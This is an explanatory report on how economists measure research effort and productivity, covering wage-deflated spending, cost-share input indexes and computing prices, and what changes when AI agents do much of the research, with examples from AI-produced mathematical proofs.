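# How to count research effort when AI does the work of scientists

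## What does it mean to measure research effort, and why does AI make it harder?

Research productivity is the output of research divided by the effort behind it. Economists use this ratio to judge whether technology is becoming harder to advance, and governments and companies use it to guess what they would gain from another scientist or another million dollars. Research effort, which economists also call research input, is the quantity of resources that go into research in a given period, mainly working time but also equipment, materials and computing power. For decades, statisticians could measure it well enough by counting scientists, or by adding up the money spent and working out how many scientists it could have paid for. Artificial intelligence (AI) undermines both methods because AI systems now do part of the work that scientists used to do but don't appear on a payroll.

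### Output, effort and productivity

The vocabulary comes from productivity statistics. The OECD's *Measuring Productivity* (2001), an intergovernmental economic organisation's manual for statistical offices, defines productivity as the volume of output divided by the volume of inputs, and states that it has no single purpose or measure. Volume here means a quantity, such as tonnes or hours, not a sum of money. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, separates labor productivity, which is output per hour worked, from total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs combined. A factory that buys more machines will usually raise its output per hour even if nobody there has learned to do anything better. Its total factor productivity may not change, because the machines also count as inputs.

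In the version that the economist Robert Solow worked out in 1957, with capital and labor as the only inputs, the calculation is:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − (capital's share × growth of capital) − (labor's share × growth of labor)

Each share is the fraction of income that goes to that input. Economists attribute any growth the inputs do not account for to total factor productivity, so they use it as a rough measure of technology for whole economies. Clancy's review of the evidence, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, cites work that traces part of the American slowdown since 2000 to consumers spending more on services and workers moving around the country less, neither of which has much to do with technology.

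Research enters through the idea production function, the relation between research effort and the technical progress it yields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use its simplest form:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × number of researchers

In symbols this is Ȧ/A = αS, where A is the level of technology, Ȧ/A is its proportional growth per year, S is the number of scientists and α is their productivity. If 1,000 plant breeders raise crop yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 2,000 breeders to get the same 2%, research productivity has halved. In many growth models, α is constant. Bloom and colleagues found it falling almost everywhere they looked and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find.

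The output in this equation is a percentage, which is a debatable convention. Clancy gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly flat while yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. Research was as productive at the end as at the start if output is measured in bushels, but less productive if it is measured as a percentage, because the annual gain fell from 1.5% to 1%. From here on, this report uses percentages, as is usual in growth economics.

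*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses a fuller version from the economist Charles Jones, Ȧ/A = θA^(−β)I^λ, where I is research input and θ is a constant. If β is above zero, each advance makes the next one harder. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because researchers get in each other's way. Measured productivity can therefore fall for either reason.

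Whichever form one prefers, the definition of productivity as a ratio gives an accounting identity in growth rates:

growth in output = growth in effort + growth in productivity

"Output" means the flow of new ideas. If technology advances by a steady 2% a year, that flow is constant, so every percentage point of growth in effort appears as a percentage point of decline in research productivity. Research productivity is not observed directly but calculated by dividing output by effort, so an error in counting effort produces an error in productivity in the opposite direction. A statistician who misses 10% of the effort divides by 0.9 of the true figure and reports productivity about 11% too high.

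If a statistician misses 10% of research effort every year, the measured level of productivity is wrong but the trend is right. An error that grows distorts the trend as well. Suppose an agency counts only human researchers, and over five years their share of research effort falls from 100% to 50% as AI takes on the rest. By the end, measured productivity is twice its true level, because the error has inflated it by about 15% a year. If true productivity fell by 5% a year over that period, the published series would show it rising by 9% a year.

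### Money, prices and quantities

Effort is a quantity, but laboratories' records are mostly in money. Spending is price multiplied by quantity, so effort is spending divided by a deflator, a series that tracks the price of what the money buys.

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, shows how much this step can matter. Congress doubled it in five years, to $27.167 billion in fiscal 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*. The budget kept growing in unadjusted dollars, including by 3% to 9% every year from 2016 to 2023. After dividing by a price index for biomedical research, Sekar and Angert (2026) estimate that the 2026 budget buys 10.3% less than the 2003 budget did. Using unadjusted dollars to measure effort would suggest that American medical research had expanded.

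That index works tolerably well because the prices in it mostly move in the same direction. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of how far AI speeds up its own development, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that no ready-made deflator fits AI research, since the price of computing falls quickly while wages do not. For example, if a laboratory's spending triples while the average price of its inputs falls by a third, its effort has grown by a factor of 4.5. Dividing the same spending by a wage that has risen 10% would make effort appear to have grown by a factor of only 2.7.

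Four measures of effort recur in the literature:

- **Wage-deflated spending** is the research budget divided by a researcher's wage, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired.
- **Headcount** is the number of human researchers, often in full-time equivalents, so that two half-time scientists make one.
- **Computing power** is the amount of calculation that research consumes, whether in operations, in chips or in hours of chip time.
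- **Human-equivalent researchers** are AI work restated as the number of people it would take to do it.

Choosing a measure of research effort was difficult well before AI. Erdil and colleagues describe how an analyst of chess programs could count the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count grows much faster than the broad one. Bloom and colleagues gave up on studying the falling price of light because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it, and they could not build a data series that covered research on all of them. Erdil and colleagues also tried picking the input measure that best predicts progress, but they report that often no measure of effort predicts it better than assuming that effort makes no difference. The choice of measure therefore has to rest largely on reasoning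 about what each one leaves out.

### How AI enters research

AI does three kinds of thing in a laboratory, and each leaves a different trace in the books.

As a tool, AI speeds up the people who use it. A biologist who uses it to write an analysis script in a minute instead of an afternoon still counts as one researcher. Headcount stays the same while output rises, so the gain appears as higher productivity per researcher, much as adding machines to a factory raises output per worker.

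AI acts as a worker when it carries out whole tasks that a person would otherwise have done. This work uses inference compute, the computing power that runs a finished model, and that use has been rising fast from a low base. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on what any laboratory spends on this. The line between worker and tool is blurry, since the same model may answer a question and take over the project an hour later.

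Another input is experimental compute, the computing power that experiments use. In AI research, an experiment is typically a trial training run, which tests an idea on a model that nobody intends to release. Experimental compute is a form of research equipment, as a telescope is for an astronomer, so it is an old kind of input, but a very large one. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that it made up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, with only 10% going to the final training of products.

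A company's bill for chips covers both AI workers and experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking computing's share of research spending, because that share should rise as AI takes over work from staff. But it would also rise if the same staff ran bigger experiments, so the paper pairs it with another metric that could help distinguish the two kinds of spending. If this year's model is better than last year's at the same price, the improvement doesn't show up in spending at all, and people disagree about whether to count it as more effort or higher productivity.

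### Substitutes and complements

Whether we can add AI work to human work depends on how the two combine. In a biology laboratory, for example, each experiment might need a technician to pipette the samples and an incubator shelf to grow them on. A pipetting robot is a substitute for the technician because either can do the job, and the laboratory will switch to whichever is cheaper. The shelf is a complement to both, since the pipetted samples and the shelf are useless without each other.

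Suppose the laboratory has ten technicians and ten shelves and completes ten experiments a week. It then buys robots that do the work of ten more technicians but adds no shelves, so it still completes ten experiments a week. With ten more shelves, it would have completed twenty. A statistician who counts the robots as ten extra technicians will record that labor has doubled and productivity has halved, and someone may conclude that biology has become more difficult when the laboratory was only short of shelves.

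Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one and complements if it is below one, in which case the scarcer input limits output. AI can be both a substitute for human researchers and a complement to them. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), AI replaces people on some research tasks but cannot do others at all. Because the tasks are complements, the ones left to humans limit total output however cheap the rest become. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes the same bottleneck in several economists' models of automated research.

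Nobody has a firm number for how strong the bottleneck is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity between computing and labor from the choices AI companies made between 2014 and 2024 as the relative price of the two changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The study had to assume that AI contributed no intellectual labor before 2025, so that human staff did all the research labor, and that assumption doesn't hold for later years.

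### What went into the Navier–Stokes proof?

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. An AI system proved that it can, for a fluid under a smooth external force. A few years ago, a statistician could easily have recorded the effort behind such a result by counting the mathematicians who worked on it and the years they spent.

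OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports the research effort in several units. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 AI agents (copies of a model that act on their own and exchange messages) running at once. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the cost of the computing at several million dollars.

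If all 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the total would be 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. This figure is hard to interpret because no one has established that an hour of an agent's work is equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's.

Besides choosing a unit, measuring research effort requires deciding which attempts to count and how to price them. OpenAI set its agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, using about 300 billion tokens in total, more than twice what went into Navier–Stokes. Ordinary research budgets include the projects that fail. The Bureau of Labor Statistics requires any change in the scope of output to carry over to the inputs, and by that rule, dividing one success by the tokens spent on that success alone overstates the productivity of the whole process. The programmer Simon Willison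 calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, a weaker OpenAI model, but OpenAI has not said what the internal model costs to run.

Another cost is making the model. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats software as a capital asset, which a firm buys once and uses for years, and assigns each year a rental price for its services. A trained model fits that description reasonably well, except that OpenAI was still training this one and replaced it with a newer version partway through.

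OpenAI's staff did some of the work by choosing the problems, writing the prompts, moving agents to Navier–Stokes after a related problem was solved, and passing useful findings between groups of agents. OpenAI did not report their hours in its announcement. The method also relied heavily on years of work by two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official problem description, told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story. In the idea production function, their earlier papers are part of A, the knowledge that already existed, so they add nothing to the effort counted for September 2026. This is the standard treatment and probably the right one, but it makes the week's research appear to have taken remarkably little effort.

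Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Their contributions are even harder to separate. Alpöge brought the problem to the right setting, and then, he wrote in a letter, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The letter's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, so a headcount would include one mathematician for six weeks. The computing power can't be counted because Alpöge did not disclose how much the proof had used, as the blog Grey Enlightenment observed in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

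## Why do economists divide research spending by a wage?

A research budget covers both people and equipment, and accountants track it even when nobody records who did what, so spending divided by a wage is a convenient measure of research effort. Bloom and colleagues call this measure the "effective" number of researchers. Their paper, which was a working paper in 2017 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, is the best-known application of the method.

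The reason for dividing research spending by a wage comes from a model of economic growth. The reason isn't obvious, because laboratories also buy microscopes, chemicals and computing time, and a scientist's salary is not the price of any of them.

### From spending to effective researchers

In what growth economists call a lab equipment model, research uses up the same all-purpose good that households consume and firms invest. New technology is proportional to the amount of that good spent on research:

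Ȧ = αR

Ȧ is the amount added to technology in a year, R is research spending after inflation, and α is the new technology that each unit of spending yields. Output, Y, comes from capital K, workers L and technology A through a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which each input earns a fixed share of income:

Y = K^c × (AL)^(1−c)

Here c is a fixed number between zero and one. Dividing both sides by Y^c and rearranging gives:

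Y = (K/Y)^(c/(1−c)) × A × L

If research takes a share s of output, then R = sY. Putting this into the first equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

Ȧ/A = α(K/Y)^(c/(1−c)) × sL

The term sL is the share of output that goes to research, s, multiplied by the workforce, L, so it is measured in people. On a balanced growth path, where capital and output grow at the same rate, K/Y is constant. If α is also constant, a fixed number of people produces the same percentage growth in technology every year.

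National accounts do not report sL, but they do report spending and wages. In the model the wage w is a fixed fraction v of output per worker, so w = vY/L. Dividing spending by it gives:

R/w = sY ÷ (vY/L) = sL/v

Spending divided by the wage is therefore proportional to sL, and it can stand in for the number of scientists. Research productivity, the growth rate of technology per effective researcher, becomes:

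(Ȧ/A) ÷ (R/w) = αw/A

When wages rise in step with technology, w/A is constant, so measured productivity changes only if α does. Bloom and colleagues wanted this property because they were testing a prediction of many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. If that were true, a government could permanently raise the growth rate by paying for more research.

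### What a price index would show instead

Research spending adjusted only for inflation (R) can rise even when the number of effective researchers (R/w) stays the same. Clancy's review gives a numerical example. Suppose that, in inflation-adjusted dollars, American scientists earn $20,000 a year in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, and an industry's research spending rises from $20 million to $80 million. Spending quadruples, but the industry has 1,000 effective researchers in each year.

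Now suppose that technology has also quadrupled and that a dollar of research yields as much new technology as before. Four times the spending adds four times as much technology to a level that is four times higher, so the growth rate is the same in both years. An economist who divides spending by the wage finds that research productivity has not changed, but one who divides by a general price index counts four times the effort for the same growth rate and concludes that productivity has fallen by three quarters. This false decline is about 2.8% a year, the same rate at which the real wage rose.

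If salaries take half the budget in both years, as Clancy assumes, the 1,000 effective researchers correspond to 500 actual scientists in both 1950 and 2000. The other half of the budget buys $10 million of equipment and materials in 1950 and $40 million in 2000, so each scientist has four times as much to work with. The effective count deliberately excludes this improvement. In a growing economy, researchers should get better tools without anyone making a greater effort, and the growth models being tested account for that when they predict steady progress.

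The ratio of effective to actual researchers is one divided by labor's share of the budget, so it is two when salaries make up half the budget and four when they make up a quarter. As long as that share is stable, both counts grow at the same rate and it hardly matters which one an economist uses. The share has been fairly stable in the United States. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, report that effective researchers grew by 2.45% a year between 1968 and 2019 and actual research labor by 2.10%, so the two counts diverged by about a fifth over half a century. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, likewise found that their spending-based series closely tracks the number of full-time-equivalent American researchers.

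### What the measure does well

Research spending divided by a wage includes inputs that a headcount leaves out. If a laboratory dismisses ten technicians and spends their salaries on robots, its headcount falls by ten, but its effective number of researchers stays the same.

Dividing by a wage also weights researchers by their pay, so someone who earns twice the average graduate wage counts as two researchers. Bloom and colleagues consider this an advantage because a field that expands quickly may have to hire less able people, and a headcount would count them the same as everyone else. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use earnings data to argue that the average ability of researchers has fallen substantially as the research sector has grown. They attribute a substantial part of the measured decline in research productivity to this change,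 which they expect to be transitional.

Dividing by a wage also converts a program's cost into an equivalent amount of labor. If graduates earn $100,000, a $1 billion program uses resources worth what 10,000 graduates could have earned elsewhere, whether the money goes on salaries or telescopes. This is the right quantity for deciding how much of its labor a society should give up for faster progress, even when the laboratory has few human employees.

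### How far productivity fell

For the American economy, Bloom and colleagues measure research output by the growth of total factor productivity in each decade. They measure spending as investment in "intellectual property products" in the national accounts, which is mostly research and development but includes software, music, books and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that pace, research productivity halves roughly every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

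Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23 in the 41-fold fall, and slower growth accounts for the rest, a factor of less than two. The result therefore depends mostly on how one counts effort.

National figures could still be misleading. If an economy keeps adding new products, the total number of researchers can rise while the number working on each product stays the same. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise for individual technologies. Their best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or 35% growth a year. They collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, and used each firm's patents to estimate how much of its research concerned semiconductors. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since they treat the growth of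 chip density as constant, research productivity fell by the same factor.

The answer changes a good deal with the firms and the research that one includes:

| Research counted | Fall in productivity, 1971–2014 | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold | −6.8% |
| Every firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | −4.8% |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and makers of memory and other specialised chips | 11-fold | −5.6% |
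| All spending by specialist chip firms, with conglomerates and the same chip makers weighted down | 26-fold | −7.6% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | −13.6% |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold | −13.6% |

The last two rows mainly reflect Intel's growth from a small company into a very large one. In 1971 Intel did only 0.4% of the semiconductor research in the data, so a series that starts with Intel alone misses nearly all the early effort. The same error could occur in any study of a young industry whose first firms have since disappeared, which is why Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild. Without the two Intel rows, the estimates run from 8 to 26.

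Most results for crops were similar. From 1969 to 2009, research on more productive corn seed rose 23-fold, and the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. When research on pesticides and other crop protection is included, the rise is 5-fold and the fall 12-fold. For cotton, however, this broader count shows research productivity rising by 1.3% a year. In pharmaceuticals, where Bloom and colleagues counted the new drugs American regulators approved each year, research effort rose 9-fold between 1970 and 2014 and research productivity fell 5-fold.

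They also looked at publicly traded American companies, using growth in sales, market value, employment and revenue per worker as rough signs of innovation. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average. In *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, Clancy would not find these figures convincing by themselves, since a firm can increase its sales by entering a new market without inventing anything. But he finds them more persuasive alongside the other evidence, and he cites a study that found a similar decline among German firms and a steeper one among Chinese firms. Another study he cites found exceptions in information services. In Germany, for example, that sector's productivity growth per effective researcher was higher in 2006–2015 than in the decade before.

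Some of the research in these counts had aims that yields and transistor counts don't measure, such as drought resistance in crops and energy savings in chips. Clancy accepts this but calculates that, for the productivity of corn research to have stayed constant, the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95%. In semiconductors, the share aimed at fitting more transistors on a chip would have had to drop from 100% to about 5%.

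A field's research productivity can fall steeply even if the field is not running out of ideas especially fast. Bloom and colleagues estimate β, which measures how much harder each advance makes the next one, by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology improves. For Moore's Law, β is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2. For the whole economy, it is more than 3. Chip research has by far the mildest diminishing returns of the technologies in the study. Its productivity fell quickly because the industry was adding researchers rapidly, presumably because better chips were so valuable. The same can happen in any field with rapidly growing budgets, including AI.

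### Which wage?

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. Data on this income do not go back to the 1930s, so they extend the series using gross domestic product (GDP) per person.

Bloom and colleagues point out a weakness in dividing by the average college graduate's wage. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, and the average graduate's pay will then rise more slowly than the pay of someone of fixed ability. Dividing by a wage that rises too slowly makes research effort seem to grow too fast, which exaggerates the fall in research productivity. As a rough correction, they made the wage grow one percentage point a year faster. They also tried dividing by GDP per person, which the theory permits because wages in the model are a fixed fraction of output per worker.

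| Deflator | Whole economy | Moore's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate wage | −5.1% a year | −6.8% a year |
| Graduate wage growing one point faster | −4.1% a year | −5.8% a year |
| GDP per person | −4.4% a year | −5.6% a year |

Research productivity still declines when the faster-growing wage is used, but by about a percentage point a year less. Over the seven decades or so of the national data, that difference would reduce the 41-fold fall to roughly 20-fold. The appendix also covers two broader measures that were not in the working paper, the total factor productivity of the semiconductor industry and of American agriculture. With GDP per person as the deflator, research productivity fell by 4.4% a year for semiconductors and 2.4% a year for agriculture.

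All these deflators are economy-wide. Growiec and colleagues instead use the pay of researchers themselves, and the choice matters most in a boom. Suppose two companies compete for the same ten specialists and bid their pay up from $200,000 to $1 million, while ordinary graduates earn $100,000. Dividing spending by the graduate wage makes measured effort rise from 20 researchers to 100, although the same ten people are doing the same work. Dividing by the specialists' wage keeps it at ten. But if the companies had replaced ten ordinary specialists with ten far better ones at the higher salary, dividing by the specialists' wage would miss a real improvement. A general wage is better for measuring what research costs society, while the field's own wage is better for measuring how much work researchers are doing, provided that the mix of talent has not changed much.

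Duplicated work could also explain part of the measured decline. Bloom and colleagues reran their calculations with λ, the exponent on research effort, set at 3/4, so that doubling the number of researchers increases the flow of ideas by only 68%. The annual decline shrank to 4.1% for the economy and 5.1% for Moore's Law. They kept the simpler version as their main estimate, partly because economists do not agree on the right exponent and partly because pay already adjusts for declining talent.

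### Is a constant gain a decline?

A more basic objection, which also came up with corn yields, is that a steady absolute gain need not count as a decline. Clancy gives the example of a cook who invents one recipe a year. The stock of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are 10 and by 1% when there are 100. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short commentary on the working paper, similarly questioned why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

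Clancy answers that the growth models already assume something very like the cook. In the equation Ȧ = αR, constant real spending produces a constant absolute gain, one recipe a year. But a constant number of effective researchers has a budget that rises with wages, so in a growing economy the cook gets a better kitchen and a larger library every year and should invent more recipes. If the budget grows as fast as the stock of recipes, the percentage gain holds steady. The evidence shows that researchers with steadily growing budgets have still failed to maintain the percentage gain.

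This answers the objection as it applies to the deflator. It doesn't show that a percentage is the natural unit for every technology, and Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. Clancy defends percentages on practical grounds, arguing that people care about them because they are used to computers and incomes improving at a roughly steady rate, and that keeping up that rate now takes more effort.

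The algebra also shows that the deflator has to match the measure of output. Spending should be divided by a wage when output is the growth rate of technology, but adjusted for inflation when output is a plain count of new ideas, since Ȧ/R equals α. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, take the second approach, using patents as their count of ideas. In census data on all American firms, they find that patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. They argue that slow growth implies a shortage of ideas, as Bloom and colleagues inferred, only if ideas and economic output grow one for one, and that regulation, market structure and much else also affect growth. Patents are an imperfect count too, because many ideas are never patented.

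### What has to hold for the method to work

This method can mislead because measured research productivity equals αw/A. If the wage, w, grows more slowly than technology, A, measured productivity falls even when each dollar of research yields as much as before.

The averages that Growiec and colleagues report for 1968 to 2019 show how much this can matter. Patent applications grew by 3.2% a year and real research spending by 3.3%, so applications per real dollar barely changed. But the stock of patents in force, which serves as A in this comparison, grew by 2.4% a year, while the research wage grew by only 0.8%. The rate of new patenting relative to that stock, per effective researcher, therefore fell by 1.6% a year. Almost all of the decline comes from the gap between growth in wages and growth in the patent stock. That gap may reflect changes in patenting more than changes in technology,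 since firms could have become more willing to file, as Growiec and colleagues acknowledge. An analyst who divides by a wage still needs a reason to think the wage has kept pace with the relevant technology.

The derivation also assumes that the wage, w, is a fixed fraction of output per worker, Y/L. If automation shifted income from workers to the owners of machines, GDP per person would rise faster than wages. Dividing research spending by the wage would then show a larger increase in effort and a steeper fall in productivity than dividing by GDP per person.

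The remaining assumption is that the inflation-adjusted prices of everything else laboratories buy, such as microscopes, stay constant while wages rise with technology. Equipment then becomes cheaper relative to labor by perhaps one or two percent a year, which the method allows for. Growiec and colleagues still doubt that research equipment can be ignored. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between research capital and research labor of 0.7 to 0.8, which makes them complements, and conclude that a shortage of capital has held back American research. Their capital series adds up past research investment and writes off 15% of it each year, so it is only a rough guide to the equipment laboratories have. Wage-deflated spending can't show such a shortage, because it measures only the total budget. It also doesn't account for an input whose price falls much faster than the model assumes,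 as the price of computing power does. A laboratory can then buy far more of that input each year even if its budget, divided by a wage, has hardly grown.

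## How wrong is the wage as a deflator when much of the budget buys computing power?

Dividing research spending by a wage treats the whole budget as if it were spent on people. The size of the error depends on how much of the budget goes on computing and how far the price of computing diverges from wages. For a conventional laboratory, the error is usually less than one percentage point a year, but for an AI company it can easily exceed 20.

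### Weighting each input by its cost

To measure the error, we need a count of effort that tracks quantities rather than money. Cunningham and colleagues use a share-weighted input index, in which the growth of effort is the average growth of the inputs, each weighted by its share of spending:

growth of effort = sum over all inputs of (cost share × growth of the input)

For an AI company, the inputs are human researchers, experimental compute and the inference compute that runs AI workers.

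The same figure can be calculated from the accounts. Spending on an input is price times quantity, so its growth is the growth of the price plus the growth of the quantity. Averaging over all the inputs and rearranging gives:

growth of effort = growth of spending − growth of input prices

Here the growth of input prices is also an average weighted by cost shares.

These sums are exact only for very small changes, so economists use log points, which are 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new value to the old. A 2% rise is about 2 log points, a tripling is 110, and a 30% fall is −36. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its budget on staff and 40% on computing. In one year, its staff grows by 10 log points and its computing by 50, so effort grows by 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 26. If pay rises by 5 and the price of computing falls by 20, spending grows by 21 and input prices fall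 by 5 on average, so spending adjusted for prices also grows by 26.

### Why use cost shares?

Ideally, the weight on each input would be its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when a laboratory gets 1% more of that input. Nobody observes elasticities directly, but a laboratory that minimizes its costs reveals them through its spending.

If an extra $1 million of computing would add more to a laboratory's research than an extra $1 million of staff, the laboratory can do more research for the same money by shifting its budget toward computing. It should keep shifting until an extra dollar adds the same amount whether it is spent on computing or staff. If computing takes 70% of the budget at that point, 1% more computing costs 0.7% of the budget. Because an extra dollar adds the same amount either way, this raises research effort by 0.7%, just as a 0.7% larger budget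 would.

In symbols, let effort R depend on inputs X₁, X₂ and so on, with prices p₁, p₂ and so on. At the lowest cost for a given R, every input satisfies:

pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ

The derivative ∂R/∂Xᵢ is the effort that one more unit of the input adds, and μ is the cost of one more unit of effort, which is the same for every input. Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ and dividing by total spending gives the cost share:

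Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ × Xᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ(∂R/∂Xⱼ × Xⱼ)

If doubling every input doubles R, a result called Euler's theorem makes the denominator equal to R. The cost share is then:

Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ) × (Xᵢ/R)

Cunningham and colleagues point out that assuming R doubles when every input doubles loses no generality, because R is only an index of inputs. Any diminishing returns to effort belong in λ, the exponent on effort in the idea production function.

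The argument fails when laboratories do not minimise costs. The biology laboratory that bought ten robots but no shelves to go with them is an extreme case, because the robots have a positive cost share but zero elasticity.

Shortages have a similar effect. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the market in early 2026 for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. On-demand rentals of every type had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. A laboratory that cannot rent more chips at the going price may spend half its budget on computing even though 1% more computing would raise its research effort by 0.7%. If its computing grows by 60 log points and its staff by 20, the index shows effort growing by 40 log points when it actually grew by 48.

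Long contracts also make computing's share of a company's costs a less accurate measure of its proper weight. According to SemiAnalysis, AI companies dominate the market for rentals of four to five years. If a company fixed its price in 2024, its cost share still reflects that price, even if the chips are now worth far more. To weight computing correctly, an analyst would have to use what the company could get for those chips today.

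Cunningham and colleagues argue that cost shares remain informative even when companies choose badly, because they show what each company believes an extra unit of an input is worth. That is useful evidence because the companies have money at stake, but it would not reveal a mistake that the whole industry shares, such as overrating large experiments.

### How large is the error?

With only two inputs, people and computing, the error takes a few lines to derive. Let S be computing's share of spending, so that labor's share is 1 − S. The index gives:

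true growth of effort = growth of spending − (1 − S) × wage growth − S × growth of the computing price

Dividing by a wage gives:

wage-deflated growth = growth of spending − wage growth

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves:

error = S × (wage growth − growth of the computing price)

A positive error means the wage deflator understates growth in research effort and therefore overstates growth in research productivity by the same amount.

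In a conventional laboratory, equipment might take 30% of the budget while wages rise 2 log points a year faster than equipment prices. Deflating by the wage would then understate the growth of research effort by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points a year. Bloom and colleagues found American research productivity falling by about 5% a year, and an error of this size would not change their conclusion. Correcting it would make the fall slightly steeper, although their method deliberately leaves out better equipment.

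Suppose an AI company spends 70% of its research budget on computing. This share is realistic, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If wages rise by 4 log points a year and the price of computing falls by 30 log points (about 26%), the error is 0.7 × (4 + 30) = 23.8 log points a year, about as much as the conventional laboratory accumulates in 40 years. If the price fell by a full 30%, the error would be about 28 log points a year.

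If the company's spending triples in a year, research effort grows by 106 log points (2.9-fold) with the wage deflator and 130 (3.7-fold) with the index. Effort is rising fast by either measure, but the choice of deflator can change the return to research, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They use it to judge whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If it also triples, the return is 1.04 with the wage deflator and 0.85 with the index.

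The sign of the error reverses if the price of the input rises faster than wages. Whether it does can depend solely on whether the input is measured in units of computing or in experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the price of computing fell steeply relative to wages at four AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but the price of an experiment close to the size of the largest models rose faster than wages. The price of chips also rose in 2026.

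### Which price of computing?

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that between 2023 and 2025, before the shortage, American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion to $219 billion a year, while the computing power it bought rose almost tenfold. Dividing spending by computing power implies that the price of computing fell by about 22% a year.

The 22% figure, however, is based on the assumption that the rent for each type of chip never changed. All of it therefore comes from companies switching to newer chips that do more calculation per dollar, so it is a poor guide to a year when rents moved sharply.

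Renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. That increase of 32 log points is enough to cancel more than a year of gains from newer chips. Demand had jumped, partly because companies were running many AI agents. Memory was also scarce, and contract prices for two common types were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent.

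The shortage lasted through the autumn. On a November earnings call, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said some customers were renewing leases on H100-generation chips at up to twice the original price (Eastmoney, *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租*, 2026). Rents for the newer B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch.

Even the rent of a single chip is uncertain. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised price was $3.53. The rise from SemiAnalysis's March figure is 17% using the transaction price and 50% using the advertised price.

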